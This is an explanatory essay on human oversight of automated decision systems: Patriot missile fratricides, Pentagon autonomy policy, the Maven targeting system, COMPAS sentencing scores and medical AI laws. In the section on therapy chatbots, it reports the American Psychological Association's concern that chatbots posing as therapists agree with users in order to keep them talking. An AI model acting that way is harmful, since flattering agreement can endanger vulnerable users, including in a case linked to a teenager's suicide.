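The shootdowns were strong evidence that Hawley's warning had been right. An officer who had helped investigate them told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself reported this praise, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and the board recommended giving them more control.

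The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, made the most forceful change. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added another check on decisions to fire, trained crews on incidents like those in Iraq, and taught them to question the computer's identification of a target. Vane invited Hawley's team to study the problem, and his successor kept the team on to help carry out its recommendations.

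However, by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of incident still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

The restrictions also created a risk, because a ballistic missile may arrive before a crew can get permission to fire. Hawley wrote that the Air Force had in effect taken Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq had fired no more missiles at it. Until then, Patriot had worked well against Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported nine interceptions out of nine and credited them with saving many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

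Hawley accepts the military argument that a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot, and that people could die because the operators trusted the machine too little. The case for automatic fire is strongest when nearly everything approaching is hostile and crews have only seconds to respond. Crews in Iraq had little time, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

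### The Pentagon's directive

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before the military fields them. Human-supervised defences like Patriot, which protect bases against sudden or massed attacks, are largely exempt from that review. The directive also calls for realistic tests, proper training and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

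The January 2023 revision kept the central phrase, added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and set up a working group to support the reviews. Both versions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review for urgent military need. Officers and officials have to obey the directive, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the Patriot incidents influenced the 2012 directive. Its requirements on testing, training and controls address what went wrong in Iraq. Paul Scharre, who had a leading role in the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems between 2008 and 2013, later wrote the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* and called the lessons from Patriot vital. But he wrote that more than four years after the directive came out, so it doesn't show what the drafters relied on. The 2023 changes seem to come more from the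 Pentagon's general policy on AI than from any operator's complaint.

Hawley doubted that such wording achieves much. For about 20 years, air defence systems had operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he wrote, it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The phrase "appropriate levels" is also open to interpretation.

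*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes certifying automated weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract. ARI argues that design choices largely determine how well people can supervise a weapon, so starting with the operator is too late. Certification would resemble that of airliners, and it would have suited the Patriot missile system, whose automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. The main objection is that certification could delay weapons that soldiers need, and it would still depend on tests that resemble real combat.

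### Thirteen years in Geneva

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule had earlier prevented a ban on landmines. Its members agreed to the talks in November 2013, and experts first met in Geneva the following May. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 governments endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

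Roboticists were among the first to warn about autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and in 2015 leading AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". In 2021 the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and strictly limiting the rest.

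Military officers shared some of these concerns. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. But he was defending the Pentagon's existing policy and did not ask for a treaty.

The campaigners have had less evidence than the surgeons who helped ban landmines. Patriot shows that supervision can fail, but it was defending troops against missiles, and few people want to prohibit that use. Much of the case for a ban rests on what future weapons might do, or on the moral claim that a machine should never choose to kill a person, which accident records can't prove or disprove. The United States has replied that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and that automation could make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

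On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Other governments could write a treaty without them, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind two of the most important military powers.

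### Maven and the school in Minab

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that recommends targets and leaves a person to approve the attack. The American military's Maven system is one example. Google staff protested in 2018 against helping to build it, and Palantir, a data analysis company, now supplies it.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Commanders value such speed because an enemy missile launcher that survives the first hours can move or fire. The strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target.

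One American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, but the cause is much less certain. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). These explanations could both be true, because software can process an old record correctly and still direct an attack at a building that has since become a school. Without the findings, outsiders cannot establish what Maven contributed, or who gave the warnings and when.

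Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Hawley's work on Patriot raises the question of whether that human had the time, information and training to disagree with the software.

Anthropic had separately asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government could reasonably argue that a military that depends on a supplier's software would not want the supplier to decide how it may fight. Anthropic could reply that a company that knows its product's weaknesses should not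 have to sell the product for uses it considers unsafe.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that courts have split over the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but in mid-November the ruling still stood and the company had not obtained the assurances it wanted.

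## Why did warnings about sentencing algorithms produce cautions and few bans?

A judge can take as long as she needs to decide a sentence, whereas a Patriot missile crew may have only seconds to overrule its computer. In Wisconsin and several other American states, judges may see a computer-generated score of how likely the defendant is to commit another crime. Defence lawyers, researchers, some judges and the creator of one of the programs have warned against letting such scores decide who goes to prison.

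In February 2013 Paul Zilly came before a court in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to the deal. But a program called COMPAS had rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, and Judge James Babler said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. ProPublica reported the case in *Machine Bias*, an investigation published in May 2016.

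Zilly's public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, one of the two creators of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and didn't like the idea of a decision resting on it alone. Babler then cut the sentence by six months to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. Brennan's warning helped to reduce Zilly's sentence but didn't change any rule.

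### From a questionnaire to the judge's desk

COMPAS is a risk assessment instrument, a questionnaire or program that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), intended it for prison and probation staff. The score draws on 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or put to the defendant. Some concern past arrests, and others ask whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. None of the questions asks about race, but Brennan told ProPublica that leaving out everything correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

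The program scores a defendant from one to ten on each of three risks: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It also lists needs such as housing or drug treatment. In Wisconsin, the Department of Corrections attaches the results to the presentence report, which describes the defendant's background to the judge. A high score means that people with similar answers have often reoffended, not that officials have found something alarming about this particular defendant.

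Northpointe treats the COMPAS calculation as a trade secret, though it is probably fairly simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these instruments, reports that outside attempts to reconstruct the calculation suggest something close to a weighted sum. Most instruments now in use seem to rely on traditional statistics instead of machine learning.

### Who objected and who approved

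The most prominent warning came from Eric Holder, the US attorney general and a former judge, in an August 2014 speech to defence lawyers (*Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks*). He objected to basing punishment on a person's education, social background or neighbourhood, and feared that scores at sentencing "may exacerbate unwarranted and unjust disparities". But he praised the scores' use in parole decisions and in preparing prisoners for release. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study their use at sentencing. It did not, and ProPublica's journalists decided to run their own study.

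Researchers had raised doubts earlier. In 2007 a study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, was more favourable. It found that the general score met the conventional standard of accuracy but that the violence score, which was high in the case that alarmed Babler, did not.

Judges and court staff disagreed among themselves. In 2007 the Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the heads of the state courts, backed sentencing programmes based on research into what reduces reoffending. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains others in this approach, told ProPublica that risk assessments helped him fill scarce places in treatment programmes. He warned colleagues that the assessments do not show who belongs in prison. A man who had molested a child daily for a year,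 he said, might score low because he had a job. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) urged judges to take "great care". None of them called for a ban, but these are individual and official opinions and don't show what most judges think.

### What Eric Loomis argued

In early 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS gave him high scores on all three scales. The presentence report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor cited Loomis's scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under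 supervision and the risk assessment.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the score had violated his constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. Bradley (2016), in *State v. Loomis*, gave the court's answers to his three claims:

| What Loomis claimed | How the court answered |
|---|---|
| He had a right to accurate information but could not check a secret calculation | He could check the answers about his record and dispute the resulting scores |
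| He had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS describes groups | The score was only one factor, and a judge was free to disagree with it |
| COMPAS took his sex into account | Men and women reoffend at different rates, so this made the scores more accurate, and he had not proved that the judge relied on his sex |

The first answer is the weakest. Loomis's report listed 12 previous arrests. He could have challenged that number if it was wrong, but he had no way to find out how much each arrest had added to his score. The court also had trouble learning how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining COMPAS, but the court had refused.

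The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. It may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry five written cautions:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it calculates the scores.
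- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

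The last caution matches Brennan's testimony in Zilly's case. On racial disparities, the court cited ProPublica's study of Florida defendants, published two months earlier. The court would probably have required some cautions anyway, because it also drew on the California research, an article by a law professor and the corrections department's own instructions. The critics clearly influenced the content of the cautions, although they had wanted more.

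The limits bind Wisconsin's judges but are hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state's Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. Few defendants could disprove such a statement. Zilly could show that the score had lengthened his sentence only because his judge, Babler, said so.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *State v. Loomis*, predicted that the cautions would change little. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" does not learn how serious the questions are or how far to discount the score. The score may also act as an anchor, pulling her decision towards it even if she distrusts it. The comment recommended stricter measures, such as excluding instruments whose makers keep the method secret. Loomis's own case supports this criticism, since his presentence report already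 carried a warning and the judge still cited the score when he ruled out probation. The developer announced the ruling under the headline *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Two ways of counting the same mistakes

For its study, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It then checked who faced new charges within two years, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The program was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in opposite directions:

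| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but COMPAS had rated them higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but COMPAS had rated them lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of the whole group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | about 63% | about 59% |

The first two rows are ProPublica's evidence of bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score.

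equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company argued that a fair score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, so that equal shares of the Black and white defendants with a given rating go on to reoffend. The last row, which follows arithmetically from the other three, shows that COMPAS roughly passed this test. The reoffending rates come from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a statistician's analysis of ProPublica's data.

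Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), supported the company on this point. Lowenkamp worked for the office that runs probation services for the federal courts. The three found that police had rearrested 73% of white and 75% of Black defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of scores at sentencing, but they thought a false alarm about bias could stall efforts to reduce imprisonment.

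They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. That doesn't explain the disparity, because Chouldechova found that a large gap remained with a much higher cutoff. They further objected that ProPublica had tested the scores on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it also applies to Broward County, which was giving these scores to people awaiting trial.

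### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that one formula connects the two tests:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the share of a group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the instrument fails to flag.
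- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the instrument flags anyway. ProPublica's main complaint was that this differed by race.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups it misses 30% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. The reoffending rate is 50% in the first group and 30% in the second.

In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the instrument flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 233 people who don't reoffend. Since 500 people in the group don't reoffend, the false positive rate is about 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, and the instrument flags 210 of them. It also flags 140 of the 700 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20%.

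This can happen even if nobody programs the instrument to treat the groups differently. If it predicts imperfectly and the groups reoffend at different rates, it cannot have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in both. An engineer could narrow the gap in false positives by setting a higher cutoff for one group. But then two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race, and "high risk" would mean something different for each group.

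Both tests also count arrests or charges rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. COMPAS could then pass Northpointe's test and still exaggerate the danger Black defendants pose.

Which test matters more depends largely on how officials use the score. A false positive wastes a place in a drug programme if a high score is used to assign treatment, but it takes away a year of someone's freedom if the score is used to add a year in prison. Chouldechova showed that when scores are used to punish, unequal false positive rates lead directly to unequal punishment. ProPublica's finding is therefore most damaging to the use of scores for punishment, which Brennan and Wisconsin's corrections department had already advised against.

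COMPAS is harder to regulate than the Therac-25 was. An interlock made the radiation machine safer for every patient, but no change to COMPAS could satisfy both Northpointe's and ProPublica's definitions of fairness. An order to make it "unbiased" would first have to specify which kind of bias to remove.

### What judges do with a score

The best argument for the scores is that judges are not very good at predicting crime either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning program. Judges released defendants at nearly the same rate whether their predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested was 48% or 75%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor. In simulations, following the program could have cut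 crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities.

These figures are promising, but the researchers built the program for their study and assumed that judges would obey it. The instruments that courts actually use are only moderately accurate. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. Guessing would give 50%. Reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values of 64% to 73% for instruments used before trial, and 57% to 75% in the larger studies of those used at sentencing.

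In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested one of these instruments, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment calculates risk from nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and a further formula turns the result into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, then decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise.

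The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them worse, because it too often meant cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, though the assessment appeared to widen the gap between men and women. The trial covered one county and provides no direct evidence about sentencing, but random assignment makes it unusually good evidence of what a score adds to a judge's own opinion.

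For sentencing, the most detailed evidence comes from Virginia, whose courts adopted risk scores in the early 2000s. People convicted of nonviolent felonies were recommended for alternatives to jail or prison if they scored below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it, who should otherwise be very similar. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

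The scores influenced judges, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep somebody out of prison and seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the change. Imprisonment for nonviolent crimes did not fall overall, because longer sentences for people with high scores cancelled out the leniency towards people with low ones. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. ProPublica had reported that Virginia's prison population grew much more slowly after the state introduced the scores, but there was no comparison group to show whether the scores were responsible. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety.

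One reason was that judges were deliberately lenient with young people. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had always followed the recommendations, young people's chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points. A program that counts every such departure as a prediction error doesn't account for deliberate leniency.

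Overrides could also be unfair. Virginia's judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Statewide, the scores did not measurably change racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Some judges do seem to improve on a score. In a 2025 study of 62 judges, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues found that a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address hardly predicted misconduct.

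This evidence weakens both the hopes and the fears about the scores. Judges don't appear to defer to them as readily as the Harvard comment predicted. But if a warning only tells judges to use their own discretion, much of its effect depends on the judge.

### Laws after Loomis

Legislators had reasons not to ban the scores. Without them, judges would have to predict reoffending unaided, and many court leaders wanted better information. Critics could show unequal error rates but seldom an individual victim, because someone wrongly kept in prison cannot show that he would not have reoffended. Politicians may respond less to a difference in percentages than to a burned patient.

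Idaho responded to the complaint about secrecy with a 2019 law, House Bill 118, which opened the data and records behind pretrial risk assessment instruments to public inspection. The law entitles defendants to see how their own scores were calculated and bars developers from using trade secrecy to block them. An earlier draft would have banned the instruments until they were shown to be free of bias, but legislators dropped that requirement. Chouldechova's formula suggests why such a test would have been difficult to apply. The law covers only pretrial decisions, so it would not have helped a defendant like Loomis at sentencing.

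Congress extended the use of scores in prisons through the First Step Act of 2018, which required the Justice Department to create an instrument for federal prisoners, called PATTERN. Prisoners with low scores can use credits from work and training programmes to leave prison sooner. Holder had recommended something similar in 2014, when he opposed scores at sentencing but wanted prisoners to be able to lower theirs and earn earlier release. David Patton, who chaired the federal defenders' legislative committee, had doubted in 2016 that anybody could build a valid instrument for people in prison, and asked whether it would repeat existing racial biases. The Act requires regular checks for unwarranted disparities. The department's own reviews found that PATTERN overestimated reoffending for some minority groups. The department has adjusted the instrument but kept using it.

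Canada's Supreme Court went further than Wisconsin's in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown the psychological and risk assessments the prison service used on him to be valid for Indigenous people. The service had known of such concerns for years. The court held that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners, but it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not ban the assessments.

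In both cases, officials had not checked the instrument on the relevant population. The Wisconsin court made this one of its five cautions, while the Canadian court ruled that it broke the law. The main difference was that Ewert could rely on a duty of accuracy that Canada's parliament had already written into its prison legislation, whereas Loomis had only the broad constitutional right to due process.

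Some supporters later changed their minds. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American non-profit that had promoted risk assessment as an alternative to cash bail, withdrew its support in 2020, saying that the instruments relied on data shaped by racism in policing and the courts. Its earlier advocacy gave the reversal weight, but courts did not have to follow it.

American law on sentencing algorithms still varies by state. An *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) lists Alabama, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, though the Colorado law it cites concerns only sex offenders. In 2026 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still named COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment as the prominent American examples.

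The European Union has a narrow ban. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Systems that also use other evidence to assess the risk of reoffending can remain legal, but the Act classes them as "high-risk" and subjects them to extra requirements when police and other law enforcement bodies use them.

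## Are clinicians' warnings about medical AI changing the law?

Hospital staff can often point to an individual patient harmed by software, which critics of sentencing software could seldom do. When a program fails to flag a patient with a dangerous infection, the nurses and doctors on the ward usually find out within days. Since 2024, several American states have written some of the clinicians' demands into law, mostly by requiring that a licensed person make the decision rather than the software. Clinicians have had less success in winning protection for colleagues who disagree with the software.

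### What clinicians say is going wrong

Many of the complaints concern software built into electronic health records. Nurses from several health systems told their union about faulty sepsis alerts, automated handoffs between shifts, and programs that decide how many nurses a ward needs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*. Epic is a major supplier of these records. Its staffing software scores each patient's acuity, or how much care they need. A nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco said in the magazine of National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, that the score didn't account for her work teaching patients about their condition. If she is right, the program will underestimate her workload, and the ward may get too few nurses.

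Doctors have complained most about insurers that use software to refuse payment for treatment, while psychologists have complained most about chatbots that pose as therapists. Nurses say employers press them to follow software's advice against their own judgement.

*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026) draws on interviews with seven current and former nurses who advise Kaiser's patients by telephone. They said that managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice. One of them, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing that the call would worsen her average for weeks. Another, fearing a reprimand, cut short a call with an elderly woman who had just learned that she was dying.

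Kaiser replied that it does not use average call time to assess performance, and that people oversee its AI tools. Seven interviews can't show how common the pressure is. Sanchez is also a union steward, and her union was about to negotiate a contract for 25,000 Kaiser nurses. But she said she had sat in on evaluation meetings where a colleague's only fault was a long call, a claim that Kaiser's own records could test. She also said she had not seen anyone lose their job over a long call.

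The other report, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the power of AI companies. It opens with "Susan", a fictional nurse based on several real ones, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift. Wells and Park drew up their list of tools from focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources, then examined three products for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. This is a good way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but Susan's shift combines experiences that may be rare in any single hospital.

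Nurses' unions have an obvious interest in these complaints, as pilots' unions had in theirs. Mills Rodrigo writes in Tech Policy Press that National Nurses United wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of buying technology, and campaigns for legal limits on the number of patients per nurse. Other surveys show more enthusiasm for AI. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that more than 500 American nurses said they strongly believed in the technology's potential, and that nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier. McKinsey also has an interest, because it is a consultancy that advises hospitals on such changes.

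### The sepsis alert that missed two cases in three

One complaint, about a sepsis model that Epic sold to hospitals, has had a thorough outside test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. The model recalculated each patient's risk throughout their stay and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

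*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It still raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. If doctors had examined a patient every time the score crossed the threshold, they would have had to make 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis developing within the next four hours.

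Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Lowering the alert threshold would have caught more cases but given staff even more false alarms, and raising it would have had the opposite effect. The underlying problem was that the score did not distinguish well between patients who developed sepsis and those who did not. Given one of each, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures.

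In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. It also made the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little to what she knows.

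The study confirmed nurses' complaints that the product missed patients and raised useless alarms, at least for one version at one medical centre. It probably also influenced Epic, since the new version addressed several of the study's criticisms. But Epic made the changes voluntarily, and it took researchers with access to tens of thousands of records, rather than an ordinary incident report, to prompt them.

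### Doctors against automated denials

Clinicians have come closest to writing the law themselves in insurance. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. A program picked out claims where the diagnosis did not match an approved test or treatment, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said the process helped it pay for routine care faster.

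The following year the California Medical Association sponsored the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. Health plans and insurers regulated by the state may still use AI to review requests, but only a licensed physician or other licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary (BenefitsPRO, 2024). One supporter of the law, quoted by Pluribus News, wanted "physicians, not computers" to ensure that patients get the care they need. The law attracted little notice at the time because most of the public debate was about a bill on catastrophic harms from AI, which Newsom vetoed (Ninan, 2024, *Health Care, AI, and the Law*).

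This is a strong case by the four questions in the test of influence. The doctors complained before the law was passed, the law contains their main demand, and the legislative record lists them as sponsor. The answer to the last question, whether the rule would have come anyway, is less certain. Journalists and patients' lawsuits had already made automated denials a political issue, so California might well have passed some law without the association, though perhaps not this one.

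The Cigna case shows a weakness in California's law, because doctors had signed those 300,000 refusals too. The law tries to prevent such rubber-stamping by requiring insurers to consider each patient's own circumstances, but a patient who is refused can't see how long the doctor spent on the decision. John Hawley also worried about rubber-stamping by the crews who supervised Patriot missiles.

### Chatbots as therapists

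In early 2025 the American Psychological Association warned the US Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that present themselves as therapists. It cited lawsuits over two teenagers who had used such characters, one of whom had died by suicide. It was concerned that a chatbot designed to keep people talking tends to agree with them, whereas a therapist often has to challenge what a patient believes.

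Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act that August. It forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, if the client consents, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make treatment decisions by itself or detect clients' emotions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

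The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers backed the bill, and the Act contains what the profession wanted. The branch seems likely to have influenced the details, but the deaths and lawsuits in the news would have given legislators a reason to act in any case.

Therapists also compete with chatbots for clients, and some evidence suggests that a carefully designed chatbot can help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, or to wait. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, much more than among those who waited. Researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger, which a commercial product may not do, and comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends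 to make it look more effective. Still, a law that treats all AI therapy alike could keep a useful tool from people who can't afford a therapist. It could also miss much of the problem, since people confide in general-purpose chatbots that aren't sold as therapy.

### California's four bills of 2026

In 2026 California's legislature passed four bills about AI in clinical care that Newsom had to sign or veto by 30 September. The outcomes come from Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026):

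| Bill | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Require health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement; stop AI from independently doing work that needs a licence | Signed |
| SB 503 | Require developers and health facilities to look for and reduce bias in decision-support software | Signed |
| AB 2575 | Protect staff who override decision-support software; limit employers' and developers' ability to blame them | Vetoed |
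| SB 903 | Restrict AI in mental health care, for example by requiring a professional to interpret questionnaires that AI has scored | Vetoed |

The California Nurses Association, part of National Nurses United (NNU), sponsored AB 1979 and AB 2575. Its president, Sandy Reding, argued in NNU's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the bedside, and that "the corporations want machines to overrule us".

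AB 1979 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The April version required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, the bill required only "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional could still exercise independent judgement, according to another of the board's analyses. A hospital could meet that standard with a written policy and some training, even if its nurses were too busy to question an alert. The Medical Board was neutral on the July version, while the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

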